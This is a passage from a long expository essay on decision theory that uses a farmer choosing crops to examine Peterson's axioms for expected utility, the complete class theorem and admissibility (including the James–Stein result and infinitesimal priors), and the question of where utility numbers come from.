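The tests do not work without independence. Suppose a rule gives four equally probable outcomes, from best to worst, weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. It passes both tests, and it reverses its ranking when we reverse every sign, as Goodsell requires. Yet it assigns (12, 4, 4, 4) a value of 5.6 instead of its expected utility, 6. So the symmetry of the utility scale cannot by itself replace the fourth axiom.

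### Outcomes that cannot get better

Axiom 4 seems to be false for utility functions that have a maximum. If 1 is the highest possible utility and an act yields 1 on both heads and tails, a loss on heads can't be offset, because the utility on tails can't increase. Taken literally, the axiom requires utility to have no upper limit, which conflicts with Savage's seven postulates.

Peterson can meet this objection by restricting the axiom to exchanges that stay within the available range. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10, and that from the middle of the range, any sufficiently small loss can be offset by a gain that stays within it. The double exchange, starting from an act such as (5, 5), then shows as before that b = t. The rate is the same everywhere, so it also holds near the limits wherever an exchange is possible. Levelling stays within the range because it only moves outcomes towards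 their average. The act (1, 1) is already level, so axiom 1 gives its value. In the argument for irrational probabilities, we can stay within the range by first shrinking the utilities slightly towards the middle.

This repair extends the argument to bounded utility functions, but it doesn't resolve the deeper doubt about whether an agent must accept the same rate of exchange at every level.

### Whether the axiom assumes the conclusion

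A commenter under *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* thinks the fourth axiom looks circular. It allows us to adjust the utilities of equally probable outcomes as long as the value of the act stays the same. But that value is what we were trying to calculate when the outcomes differ, and axiom 1 covers only acts whose outcomes are all equally good.

Logically, this is mistaken. According to axiom 4, some exchange leaves the value of an act unchanged, but the axiom doesn't use a formula for that value. We need axiom 2 to work out the terms of the exchange. Someone who was indifferent among all acts would satisfy axiom 4, because any gain would "offset" any loss for her, but she would not be maximising expected utility.

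The objection is stronger if it concerns whether the argument can persuade. The cautious farmer doubts that a unit of utility counts for as much in a good year as in an equally probable bad one. Axiom 4 rules out this doubt by fixing a rate for trading utility between the two years that holds whichever year is better.

Peterson could reply that his utilities already measure how much each outcome is worth, so an extra unit is worth the same at any level. The farmer can agree that going from 4 to 5 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9 when she is certain to get it, but it doesn't follow that the two improvements contribute equally to the value of a gamble. The same applies to the health official. His reasoning refutes someone who would always trade one life for two in both directions, but not an official who cares more about saving an extra life on whichever side of the coin he expects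 to save fewer.

Other defenders of expected utility make this kind of assumption openly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple initial argument that a decision rule should consider every outcome and weigh each in proportion to its probability. That rules out the 0.4 rule, but the geometric mean also uses probabilities as weights, applying them to the logarithms of the utilities. *Evaluation of an Act* justifies adding up the evaluations of an act's prospects on the grounds that we can evaluate each prospect in isolation from the others.

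*Evaluation of an Act* also defends a "mean-risk principle" on the same grounds. The utility of an act is its expected utility ignoring its risk, plus the intrinsic utility of the risk itself, which can be negative. For a coin flip, the 0.4 rule has this form because it equals the expected utility minus a tenth of the gap between the outcomes. For (9, 4) that is 6.5 − 0.5 = 6. Under this rule, moving from (9, 4) to (8, 5) improves the act by narrowing the gap. Peterson's axioms forbid this unless the utility of each outcome already includes the dislike of risk. The farmer therefore has to decide whether her 6 for a dry-year maize harvest includes her feelings about having taken the gamble.

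## Finding a prior behind an undominated policy: the complete class theorem

Peterson's farmer needs a probability for a wet year before she can calculate the value of any crop. The complete class theorem lets her start without one. Like Peterson's argument, it takes her utilities as given, an assumption the next section examines.

### Policies as lists of numbers

Wald wrote for statisticians, who see data before they decide. Each of his decision problems has a set of states, a set of observations and a set of acts. It also has a chance P(x|s) of observing x when the state is s, and a utility u(a, s) for taking act a in that state. Statisticians usually work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and call the expected loss in a state the "risk".

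A policy d gives each act a a probability d(a|x) after each observation x. If these probabilities are all 0 or 1, the policy is unmixed. In state s, the policy has an expected utility of

U(d, s) = Σₓ P(x|s) Σₐ d(a|x) u(a, s).

The formula does not include the probability of the state itself. With k states, we can therefore represent a policy as a list of k numbers, or a point in k-dimensional space. If the farmer has nothing to observe, the policy of planting maize is the point (7, 6).

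Dominance is defined for policies as it is for acts, but with expected utility in each state in place of utility. A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it. A Bayes policy is a policy d that maximises Σ P(s) U(d, s) for some prior P. A set of policies is a complete class if every policy outside it is dominated by some policy in it. The set of all policies is trivially a complete class, as Abram Demski points out in his LessWrong post *Complete Class*, so a complete class theorem matters only if the class is small.

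Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and acts, and the agent may randomise. Then:

1. If a policy is best for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, it is admissible.
2. Every admissible policy is best for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

The first part has a short proof. Let d be best for such a prior P, and suppose that some policy e dominates d. Then P(s)U(e, s) is at least P(s)U(d, s) in every state and larger in at least one, because P(s) is never zero. Summing over the states gives e a higher expected utility than d, which contradicts the assumption that d is best.

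The proof fails if P assigns probability zero to some state. A farmer who is certain of a wet year finds rice at (10, 0) and a hardier strain at (10, 1) equally good, even though the hardier strain dominates.

### Why no prior supports barley

If p is the probability of a wet year, rice has an expected utility of 10p, sorghum 10 − 10p, maize 6 + p and barley 3 + 5p.

| P(wet) | Rice | Sorghum | Maize | Barley | Best |
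| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 4 | Sorghum |
| 4/11 | 3.64 | 6.36 | 6.36 | 4.82 | Sorghum or maize |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Maize |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.33 | Maize or rice |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 7 | Rice |

Sorghum is best when p is below 4/11, maize between 4/11 and 2/3, and rice above 2/3. Barley is never best, because it beats maize only if p is above 3/4 and beats rice only if p is below 3/5. It comes closest at p = 2/3, where it falls short by 1/3.

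By the second part of the theorem, some policy must dominate barley. No single crop does, but the farmer could draw one of ten tickets, with four assigned to rice and six to maize, and plant the crop drawn. This policy has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 in a wet year and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 in a dry year. Barley has utilities of 8 and 3, so the policy beats it in both kinds of year. The same is true of any policy that plants rice with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2 and maize otherwise.

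An admissible crop isn't always an improvement on barley, and Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns against inferring that it is. Maize is admissible, but if the farmer is 90% sure of a wet year, barley is worth 7.5 to her and maize only 6.9. Dominance gives her a reason to switch only to a policy that dominates barley.

If she can't randomise, nothing dominates barley, yet no prior makes it best. The second part of the theorem is therefore false for unmixed policies. Demski gives a more striking example, in which one act is worth 2 in each of two states and the alternatives are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither alternative dominates the first act, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5.5 in both states.

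The ticket policy dominates barley only in expectation. If the year is dry and she draws a rice ticket, she gets 0, when barley would have given her 3. An agent who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² doesn't average utilities over the tickets. She values the ticket policy at 7 + 0.16 × 3 = 7.48 in a wet year and 0.36 × 6 = 2.16 in a dry one, so she prefers barley in both. Counting the draw as part of the state doesn't help, because it would split the dry year into ten states, and the ticket policy would do worse than barley in four of them. So the theorem assumes that the agent already averages utilities over known chances, and it extends this averaging to states whose chances she doesn't know.

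### Turning a hyperplane into a prior

If the farmer randomises between two policies, her expected utility in each state is a weighted average of their utilities in that state. She can therefore reach any point on the line segment between the two policies' points. The set of available points is thus convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For the four crops, the set is a triangle with corners at rice, maize and sorghum, and barley lies inside it.

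Take an admissible policy at the point v, and consider all the points that would improve on v, by being at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. These points also form a convex set, and none of them is available. According to the separating hyperplane theorem, we can always place a hyperplane between two convex sets that have no point in common. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line. In general, it consists of the points y for which

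w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ = c,

where the weights w₁, …, wₖ are not all zero. The weights form a vector at right angles to the hyperplane, its normal vector. The weighted sum is at most c for every available point and at least c for every improvement on v. It is exactly c for v itself, because v is available and some improvements lie as close to v as we like.

To turn the weights into probabilities, we must show that none is negative. If we raise v by a small amount t in state j and leave it unchanged elsewhere, the new point is an improvement, so its weighted sum, c + t × wⱼ, is at least c. Therefore wⱼ can't be negative. We then divide the weights by their total to get numbers that are at least zero and add up to 1, which form a prior. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest weighted sum, so v is best for this prior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes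 with No Shame*, prove the result in the same way for losses.

For the farmer, the weights give a rate of exchange between utility in a wet year, x, and utility in a dry year, y. Switching from rice to maize loses her 3 in a wet year and gains her 6 in a dry one, and the line through these two crops is 2x + y = 20. Dividing the weights 2 and 1 by their sum gives probabilities of 2/3 for a wet year and 1/3 for a dry one. The line through maize and sorghum is 4x + 7y = 70, which gives 4/11 and 7/11. Maize is at the corner where the lines meet, and every line through that corner with a slope between theirs also supports it, so any probability of a wet year from 4/11 to 2/3 fits maize. Barley lies below both lines, with 2x + y equal to 19 and 4x + 7y equal to 53.

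So far, some of the weights could be zero. We can exclude this because finitely many acts and observations give only finitely many unmixed policies, so the available set has flat faces and finitely many corners. No direction in which the agent can move from v is a pure improvement, meaning a gain in some state without a loss in another. Because there are finitely many corners, any limit of directions in which she can move is also one in which she can move. We can therefore place a hyperplane that touches none of the directions of pure improvement, and this makes every weight positive. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, credit this stronger result to a 1954 book by David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick.

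We still have to show that these Bayes policies form a complete class. Given any dominated policy, we can choose, from all the policies that do at least as well in every state, one with the highest total utility over the states. No policy dominates it, since a policy that did would have a higher total. It is therefore admissible, and so a Bayes policy, and it dominates the policy we started with. This step works only if a highest total exists. If an agent could get any utility below 10 but never 10 itself, every policy would be dominated and no policy would be best for any prior.

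### Planting after a forecast

Suppose the farmer hears a forecast before she sows, and she knows it is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry years. With four crops and two possible forecasts, she has 4 × 4 = 16 unmixed policies. If she plants rice after a wet forecast and sorghum after a dry one, her expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 in a wet year and also 8 in a dry year. This policy dominates always planting maize, which gives her 7 in a wet year and 6 in a dry one.

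Only five of the sixteen are admissible.

| Prior P(wet) | After a wet forecast | After a dry forecast | Expected utilities (wet, dry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/8 | Sorghum | Sorghum | (0, 10) |
| 1/8 to 1/3 | Maize | Sorghum | (5.6, 9.2) |
| 1/3 to 16/23 | Rice | Sorghum | (8, 8) |
| 16/23 to 8/9 | Rice | Maize | (9.4, 4.8) |
| Above 8/9 | Rice | Rice | (10, 0) |

We could find these ranges by comparing all sixteen policies, but there is a shorter way. The expected utility of an unmixed policy d is

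Σₓ Σₛ P(s) P(x|s) u(d(x), s).

Each observation x contributes its own part to this sum, and that part depends only on the act d(x). So the farmer can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each forecast separately. Dividing the part for x by the overall probability of x doesn't change which act is best, and by Bayes' theorem it turns P(s)P(x|s) into the probability of s given x. This is her posterior, the probability she should have after the observation if she started from P. Rougier calls the result "astounding" because it reduces a search through every possible policy to a separate choice for each observation.

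With a prior of 1/2, for example, her probability of a wet year is 0.8 after a wet forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. According to the earlier table, she should plant rice after a wet forecast and sorghum after a dry one.

The theorem therefore applies to updating. Suppose the farmer's policy is to plant maize after a wet forecast and rice after a dry one, which puts her at (7.6, 1.2). Either choice would be reasonable by itself, since maize fits a posterior between 4/11 and 2/3 and rice fits one above 2/3. But her odds on a wet year should be sixteen times as high after a wet forecast as after a dry one, so no single prior fits both choices. The policy is dominated by planting rice after a wet forecast and sorghum after a dry one. An agent who avoids dominated policies acts as if she had updated a single prior by Bayes' theorem. But the theorem only covers plans that she compares before she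 hears the forecast. If she abandoned her plan after hearing it, convincing her to return to the plan would take a further argument.

Rougier draws a stronger conclusion, that admissible policies respect the likelihood principle. Under this principle, two observations should lead to the same act if the ratios of their chances in the different states are the same. Suppose a second forecaster often keeps quiet, and says "wet" in 40% of wet years and 10% of dry ones. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as the first forecaster's, so the farmer should plant the same crop after hearing "wet" from either.

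That follows only if she uses the same prior for both. Choosing sorghum after the first forecaster's "wet" fits a prior below 1/8, and choosing rice after the second forecaster's "wet" fits one above 1/3. Each choice can be part of an admissible policy for its own problem. The combination is inadmissible only if she must choose one plan for both forecasters, for instance because a coin toss will decide which one she hears.

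Demski finds it strange to assume chances for the observations in an argument meant to justify using probabilities. He proposes treating observation errors as part of the state. The farmer's problem would then have four states, one for each combination of weather and forecast, each of which would fix the forecast. The theorem still holds, but it excludes fewer policies. Planting sorghum after a wet forecast and rice after a dry one was worth only (2, 2) before, but it is now admissible because it is best under a prior on which the forecaster is usually wrong. In the original problem, the forecaster's known accuracy ruled out such a prior.

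### How much dominance excludes

Some agents avoid dominated policies without weighing states by their probability. A farmer who has no forecast and wants the best guaranteed expected utility can improve on maize by randomising. If she plants maize with probability 10/11 and sorghum with probability 1/11, her expected utility is 70/11, or about 6.36, in either kind of year, whereas maize alone gives 6 in a dry year. This policy is best for a prior that gives rain a probability of exactly 4/11, though she never estimated that probability.

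The same happens in an example from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes in statistics. A statistician sees one ball and has to guess which of two urns it came from. The first urn contains 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and the second contains 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. She loses 10 if she wrongly guesses the second urn and 6 if she wrongly guesses the first. She minimizes her worst-case expected loss by guessing the first urn after a green ball, the second after a red ball, and the first with probability 9/22 after a blue ball. Her expected loss is then 24/11 whichever urn the ball came from. The same policy also minimizes her expected loss under a prior that gives the first urn probability 6/11.

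Recognising more states can also make a policy admissible. Suppose that in some years a blight destroys every crop except barley, which is worth 9 in those years while the others are worth 0. With probabilities of 0.6 for a wet year, 0.3 for a dry one and 0.1 for blight, barley has an expected utility of 6.6, against 6 for rice, 6 for maize and 3 for sorghum. Adding one state has therefore given barley a prior that supports it. An agent who can imagine states in which odd acts pay off well may find that hardly any act is dominated.

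This problem arises in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), where a policymaker must decide from data whether to introduce a treatment. In a standard problem where enough data would reveal the treatment's effect, a 1956 result by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin shows that the complete class consists of threshold policies, which introduce the treatment if a measurement exceeds a fixed cut-off. But if even unlimited data would only narrow the effect to a range, admissibility may not exclude any of the policies under consideration, and the policymaker then needs another criterion to choose between them.

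Dominance can also exclude a policy that looks natural. Polson and Zantedeschi consider a forecaster who estimates the chance of an event by how often it has happened so far. Suppose the farmer has seen three years, all dry, and announces that the chance of a wet year is 0. Her loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what then happens, so if the next year is wet, her loss is infinite. This can happen whenever the true chance of a wet year is neither 0 nor 1, so her policy then has an infinite expected loss. For every such chance, she would do better by adding half a wet year and half a dry year to her records, which gives 0.5/4 = 0.125 instead of 0. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that this second policy is a Bayes policy for a particular prior over the true chance.

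### A curved set and a prior with a zero

The second part of the theorem can fail if there are infinitely many acts, even with only two states. Suppose the farmer can set a seed blender to any angle t from 0° to 90°, and the crop is worth cos t in a wet year and sin t in a dry one. She can also leave the field empty, which gives payoffs of (0, 0). By randomising among these options, she can reach every point of a quarter disc.

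The setting t = 0 gives the point (1, 0), which is admissible because no other policy gives as much utility in a wet year. If she gives a dry year a probability of just 0.01, her expected utility at t = 0 is 0.99. The best setting is about 0.58°, which gives (0.99995, 0.0101) and an expected utility of about 0.99005. Compared with t = 0, she loses 0.00005 in a wet year and gains about 0.01 in a dry one, which is about 200 times as much. This ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the angle shrinks, so some small turn of the blender raises her expected utility whenever a dry year has a positive probability, and (1, 0) maximises expected utility only if her prior gives a dry year a probability of zero.

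A commenter under Demski's post found the same problem with a coin. Someone announces a probability q of heads and loses (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Announcing 0 is admissible, since no other announcement does as well when the coin lands tails. But if her prior gives heads any positive probability h, she expects to lose less by announcing h. Demski had overlooked that the separating hyperplane could be parallel to an axis, and accepted the correction. Rougier's statement of the theorem has the same fault, because it requires finitely many states but not finitely many acts.

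With a curved set, every policy that is best for a prior without zeros is admissible, and every admissible policy is best for some prior, possibly one with zeros. Some policies that are best for a prior with zeros are dominated, as with the two strains of rice. The point (1, 0) is not dominated, because it is the only policy that is best when a wet year is certain. Duanmu and colleagues note that a policy is always admissible if it is the only best one for some prior.

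### Infinitely many states and the James–Stein result

Wald's own theorems cover many problems with infinitely many states, but they require two strong conditions. The set of policies must be compact, and expected losses must vary continuously. Compactness roughly means that every infinite sequence of policies comes arbitrarily close to some available policy again and again. Without these conditions, some admissible policies may not be best for any prior.

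The standard example is measuring an unknown quantity. The state is the true value, which could be any real number, and the measurement has a normally distributed error with variance 1. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. A person who uses the measurement as their estimate has an expected loss of 1, whatever the true value is.

If the prior for the quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, the best policy multiplies the measurement by v/(1 + v), and its average loss is also v/(1 + v). This is 0.9 for v = 9 and 0.99 for v = 99. As v grows, the best policy approaches taking the measurement at face value, but no prior makes the face-value policy exactly best. That policy corresponds only to an improper prior, which spreads its weight evenly over the whole number line, so its total weight is infinite instead of 1.

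Two papers from 1955 dealt with such cases. Lucien Le Cam extended Wald's theory to problems in which the complete class contains limits of Bayes policies as well as Bayes policies. Charles Stein replaced the requirement that a policy be exactly best with a weaker one. For every state s and every positive number ε, there must be a prior that gives s a positive probability P(s) and under which the policy's expected utility is within ε × P(s) of the best available.

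Any policy that meets this condition is admissible. If a rival did better by δ in state s and no worse elsewhere, the policy would fall short by at least δ × P(s) under every prior, which violates the condition when ε is smaller than δ. Stein showed that admissible policies also meet the condition under certain technical assumptions. The point (1, 0) in the quarter disc meets it. When the probability of a dry year is 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.00005, or half a percent of that probability, and the ratio of shortfall to probability goes to zero as the probability does.

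Colin Blyth's related method uses the probability of a small region of states instead of a single state, and it shows why the number of unknown quantities matters. Suppose there are m quantities, each measured with variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Under the normal priors above, the face-value policy falls short by m/(1 + v). As v grows, the probability of a small fixed region shrinks in proportion to v^(−m/2), so the ratio of the shortfall to this probability changes roughly as v^(m/2 − 1). For one quantity the ratio goes to zero, so taking the measurement at face value is admissible. For two it levels off, and Stein needed other priors to prove that the policy is still admissible. For ten it grows as the fourth power of v.

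In 1956 Stein proved that with three or more quantities the face-value policy is in fact inadmissible. He and Willard James published an explicit improvement in 1961, which multiplies all the measurements by

1 − (m − 2)/‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. The expected loss is then m − (m − 2)² × E(1/‖x‖²), which is below m for every possible set of true values.

With ten quantities, the face-value policy has an expected loss of 10. If the true values are all zero, the average of 1/‖x‖² is 1/8, so the James–Stein policy has an expected loss of 10 − 64/8 = 2. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from zero but never disappears.

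| Sum of the squared true values | Face-value policy | James–Stein policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 |

The ten quantities can be unrelated, such as a valley's rainfall and the weight of a goat. But only the total loss must matter, because the estimate of a particular quantity can get worse. Rougier writes that the result might be called "Stein's bombshell", although applied statisticians still mostly use the kind of estimate that it discredited.

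The face-value policy is a limit of Bayes policies and fits an improper prior, yet it is dominated. So enlarging the class of Bayes policies enough to include every admissible policy also brings in some inadmissible ones. The James–Stein policy is also inadmissible. If the squared measurements add up to less than 8, it multiplies them all by a negative number, and the agent would do better to estimate zero. In 1971 William Strawderman found ordinary priors, with a total of 1, whose Bayes policies dominate the face-value policy when there are at least five quantities.

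In the same year Lawrence Brown worked out, under mild conditions, which policies are admissible in this problem. Every admissible policy is best for some prior, proper or improper. To test whether a given policy is admissible, he associated it with a random motion. The policy is admissible if the motion is sure to keep returning to the region where it started. For the face-value policy, the motion is a simple random drift, which keeps returning in one or two dimensions but eventually leaves and never comes back in three or more.

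### Priors with infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and colleagues restore an exact match between admissible policies and priors by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics, gives rules for calculating with such numbers. The theorem requires only that expected losses are finite and that the agent can randomise between any two policies. Under these conditions, a policy is admissible if and only if it is best, among ordinary policies, for some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability.

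Duanmu and colleagues build their proof on the finite theorem. They show that, for an admissible policy and any finite set of rivals, some finite set of states is enough to establish that no mixture of the rivals dominates the policy. For those states, Blackwell and Girshick's result gives a prior that assigns each of them a positive probability. Duanmu and colleagues then use nonstandard analysis to treat the whole collection of states and policies as if it were finite, which lets them find one prior that works against every ordinary rival.

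In the quarter disc, we can give a dry year an infinitesimal probability. Turning the blender by any ordinary angle then loses an ordinary amount in a wet year and adds only an infinitesimal expected gain from a dry year, so (1, 0) is best. If the farmer could also turn the blender by an infinitesimal angle, (1, 0) would no longer be best, so the theorem compares only ordinary policies.

Duanmu and colleagues also prove a result without infinitesimals. If each policy's losses are bounded, the set of policies is compact and losses vary continuously with the policy, then a policy is admissible exactly when it satisfies Stein's condition with priors that are only finitely additive, like the probabilities in Savage's theorem. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) uses infinitesimals to show that a policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss is within an infinitesimal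 of the best for some prior of the new kind, if that worst-case loss is finite. Outside the Bayesian setting, *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (2026) identifies a complete class of procedures for testing many hypotheses at once. The members of this class are weighted averages of evidence rather than policies that fit a prior.

Infinitesimal priors make the theorem more general, but they are harder to interpret as probabilities that guide a decision. If a dry year had an infinitesimal probability, the farmer would prefer a bet on any single ticket to a bet on a dry year, even if there were a billion tickets. Savage's method would therefore give a dry year a probability of zero. If she still cared what she would get in a dry year, her preferences would violate P6.

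## Checking where an assumed utility function comes from

Peterson's argument and the complete class theorem both assume numerical utilities, such as the farmer's 6 for maize in a dry year. Critics object that anyone who has such numbers already has part of what an optimiser needs. The numbers contain more information than a ranking of the harvests, and both conclusions depend on that extra information.

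### Squaring the crop utilities

If we square every utility in the farmer's table, the harvests keep their order because none of the numbers is negative, but the order of the crops changes.

| Crop | Utilities (wet, dry) | Expected utility at even odds | Squared utilities (wet, dry) | Expected squared utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maize | (7, 6) | 6.5 | (49, 36) | 42.5 |
| Barley | (8, 3) | 5.5 | (64, 9) | 36.5 |
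| Rice | (10, 0) | 5 | (100, 0) | 50 |
| Sorghum | (0, 10) | 5 | (0, 100) | 50 |

Maize and barley both beat rice and sorghum on the original numbers and lose to them on the squared ones. Maize still beats barley, and rice still ties with sorghum.

A farmer who can only rank her harvests has no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other. Peterson's axioms don't determine which she should use, because levelling works on any scale. It puts maize above rice on one scale (6.5 against 5) and below rice on the other (42.5 against 50).

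Dominance between single crops depends only on the order of the harvests in each kind of year, so squaring doesn't affect it. But the complete class theorem also covers randomised policies. On the original scale, tossing a fair coin between rice and sorghum has expected utilities of (5, 5), and maize dominates it. On the squared scale, the coin toss has expected utilities of (50, 50) and dominates maize, which has (49, 36). So maize is best for a range of priors on the original scale but for none on the squared scale.

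### Utilities from lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries produce a utility scale with meaningful gaps, but only for an agent who meets their axioms, and such an agent already maximises expected utility over lotteries. Suppose instead that a farmer follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², and that the dry-year maize harvest is worth 6 to her on a scale from 0 for the worst harvest to 10 for the best. We ask her what chance of the best harvest, with the worst harvest otherwise, would be as good as getting the dry-year maize harvest for certain. She answers 77.5%, since 10 × 0.775² is about 6, and we record a utility of 7.75 instead of 6.

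We then ask what chance of the best harvest is as good as an even gamble between the maize harvest and the best one. She values the gamble at 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, so she answers 83.7%. If she maximised expected utility, the utility u of the maize harvest would satisfy 0.5u + 0.5 × 10 = 8.37, so u would be about 6.7. We get different utilities for the maize harvest from the two questions, and neither is the 6 we started with.

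If Peterson took his utilities from lotteries, his argument would lose most of its point. He presents his proof as one that doesn't rely on the independence axiom, but utilities derived from lotteries would themselves depend on that axiom. Once the farmer treats a probability of 1/2 for rain like four tickets out of eight, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms give maize a value of 6.5, so the trade-off principle isn't needed.

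The calculation might still be useful if the farmer finds it easy to answer two simple questions about lotteries but hard to compare maize with rice, because she could use her answers to make the comparison. Peterson's textbook discusses this use of the orthodox theory and raises two doubts about it. A person's first answers may be too few to settle the rest, and the theory gives no reason to keep them. The first doubt doesn't apply here, since two answers are enough to compare maize with rice. The second does apply, because if the calculation favours maize and she still prefers rice, she could just as consistently change her 0.6 as her preference.

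### Strength of preference and wellbeing

Peterson therefore needs utilities from another source. He has to defend that source and explain why an agent should average on the scale it provides.

The farmer could compare the strengths of her preferences, as in the question about which sum lies halfway between $0 and $100. She first finds a harvest halfway between the worst and the best, then harvests halfway between those, and so on until she has placed each maize harvest as precisely as she likes. This requires many harvests to compare. Suppose she considers only four, the worst, the two maize harvests and the best, and can only say which gaps are larger than which. Utilities of 0, 6, 7 and 10 and utilities of 0, 5.5, 7 and 10 both fit her answers, because the gaps come in the same order in both. At a 65% chance of a wet year, the expected utility of maize is 6.65 with the first set and 6.475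 with the second, while that of rice is 6.5 with either. So the ranking of the gaps doesn't determine which crop she should plant.

Economists of the early twentieth century distrusted such comparisons of strength of preference. When someone picks tea over coffee, we learn which she prefers, but it is hard to name a choice that would reveal how much she prefers it. A defender can reply that people make these comparisons all the time and understand one another. But even if we accept the farmer's answers, they concern harvests she is sure to get. The cautious farmer's utility for the dry-year maize harvest is 6 when measured by strength of preference and 8 when measured by lotteries, and her answers about strength give her no reason to use the 6 when she evaluates a gamble.

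Measures of wellbeing have the same gap. Health economists count quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year in perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0. If a patient finds ten years with her illness as good as eight healthy ones, each year with the illness scores 0.8. Suppose she has ten years left with the illness, and an operation would give her a 50% chance of eighteen healthy years but would otherwise kill her. The operation gives her 9 quality-adjusted life-years on average, against 8 without it. She can agree with all these numbers and still refuse the operation. Researchers can also obtain the score by asking what risk of death she would accept for a cure, but that question is about a lottery, so it raises the earlier problem.

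Averaging utilities also can't reveal that the utilities themselves are bad. A commenter under *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* recalls that when the mathematician George Dantzig tried to calculate an optimal diet, the result included 500 gallons of vinegar a day. The commenter concludes that the hard part is finding out what people value, and that Peterson's axioms do little to help with that.

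Easwaran also takes utilities as primitive. He starts from dominance and adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between acts. His conditions differ from Peterson's, but he too needs utilities whose differences are meaningful and a reason to accept indifference based on those differences.

### Choice probabilities for salmon and tuna

Peterson's 2008 monograph does propose a source. It adapts the work of the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 related the value of options to how often people choose them. On Luce's rule, the probability that someone chooses x over y is

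v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)),

where v is a positive number for each option. Peterson applies the rule to an agent's uncertainty about her own choice. If she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she will choose salmon and a 1/3 chance that she will choose tuna, her utility for salmon is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 times her utility for tuna. She doesn't have to consider any lotteries over meals.

The method fails when she has no doubt. Most people are certain that they would take $30 over $20, which would make $30 infinitely many times as good as $20. Luce warned that the scale covers only options between which nobody discriminates perfectly. Peterson's solution is to compare each sum of money with a photograph of his dead cat Carla, which is hard to price.

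| Choice | Chance of taking the money | Utility of the money, if the photograph has utility 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 or the photograph | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $30 or the photograph | 2/4 | 1 |
| $40 or the photograph | 3/4 | 3 |

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion applied Luce's rule to the last column. With utilities of 1/3 and 1, the chance of choosing $20 over $30 would be (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. But Peterson introduced the photograph because the agent is certain to take the $30.

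Another commenter replied that Peterson only derives utilities from choice probabilities and doesn't claim to recover the probabilities from the utilities. The critic answered with a case in which the agent is 99% sure of taking the $30. Luce's rule then applies directly and makes $30 worth 99 times as much as $20, whereas the photograph makes it worth 3 times as much. It would be odd if the method worked when she was 75% or 100% sure but not when she was 99% sure.

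The defender then proposed a repair that distinguishes the agent's choice probabilities before she works out her utilities from those afterwards. Beforehand, her probability of choosing salmon may be 2/3. Once she has calculated that salmon is twice as good, she is certain to choose it, and in the commenter's phrase she has "burned up" the uncertainty she used. The earlier probabilities must be consistent with each other. If her odds are 1:1 between $30 and the photograph, and 3:1 for the photograph over $20, her odds for $30 over $20 must be 3:1. Her earlier probability of choosing $30 over $20 must therefore be 3/4 rather than, say, 0.99, although her later probability may be 1.

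This removes the contradiction for someone whose earlier odds multiply in the right way, but there is little reason to expect them to. The chances partly measure how difficult the comparison is. Choosing between $20 and $30 is easy because both are sums of money, while choosing between money and a photograph is hard because they are so different. Someone who is certain to take $30.01 over $30 doesn't value the extra cent enormously. Hardly anyone begins with a 3/4 chance of taking $30 over $20 and becomes certain only after a calculation. The defender suggests that the person choosing might first learn the order of the two sums by some other means, without learning their ratio. In that case she never had the 3/4 chance, and we are attributing it to her to make the scale work.

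Choice probabilities also don't determine which utility scale to average. If we take base-3 logarithms of Peterson's utilities, $20, $30 and $40 have utilities of −1, 0 and 1. The same probabilities then fit a rule that bases the odds of choosing one sum over another on the difference between their utilities instead of the ratio. An even gamble between $20 and $40 averages about 1.67 on Peterson's scale, which is better than a sure $30 at 1, but on the logarithmic scale both are worth 0.

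Averaging logarithms amounts to using the geometric mean, and the best objection to that rule was that the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. The zero of Luce's scale isn't arbitrary. If we add 1 to the utilities of salmon and tuna, they go from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, and the chance of choosing salmon falls from 2/3 to 3/5. So if Peterson measures utility in this way, he can no longer use that objection.

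### Averaging within each state

The complete class theorem also assumes a utility function, and it assumes that the agent evaluates a policy in a given state by its expected utility, averaged over both the random draw that picks an act and the observation the agent receives.

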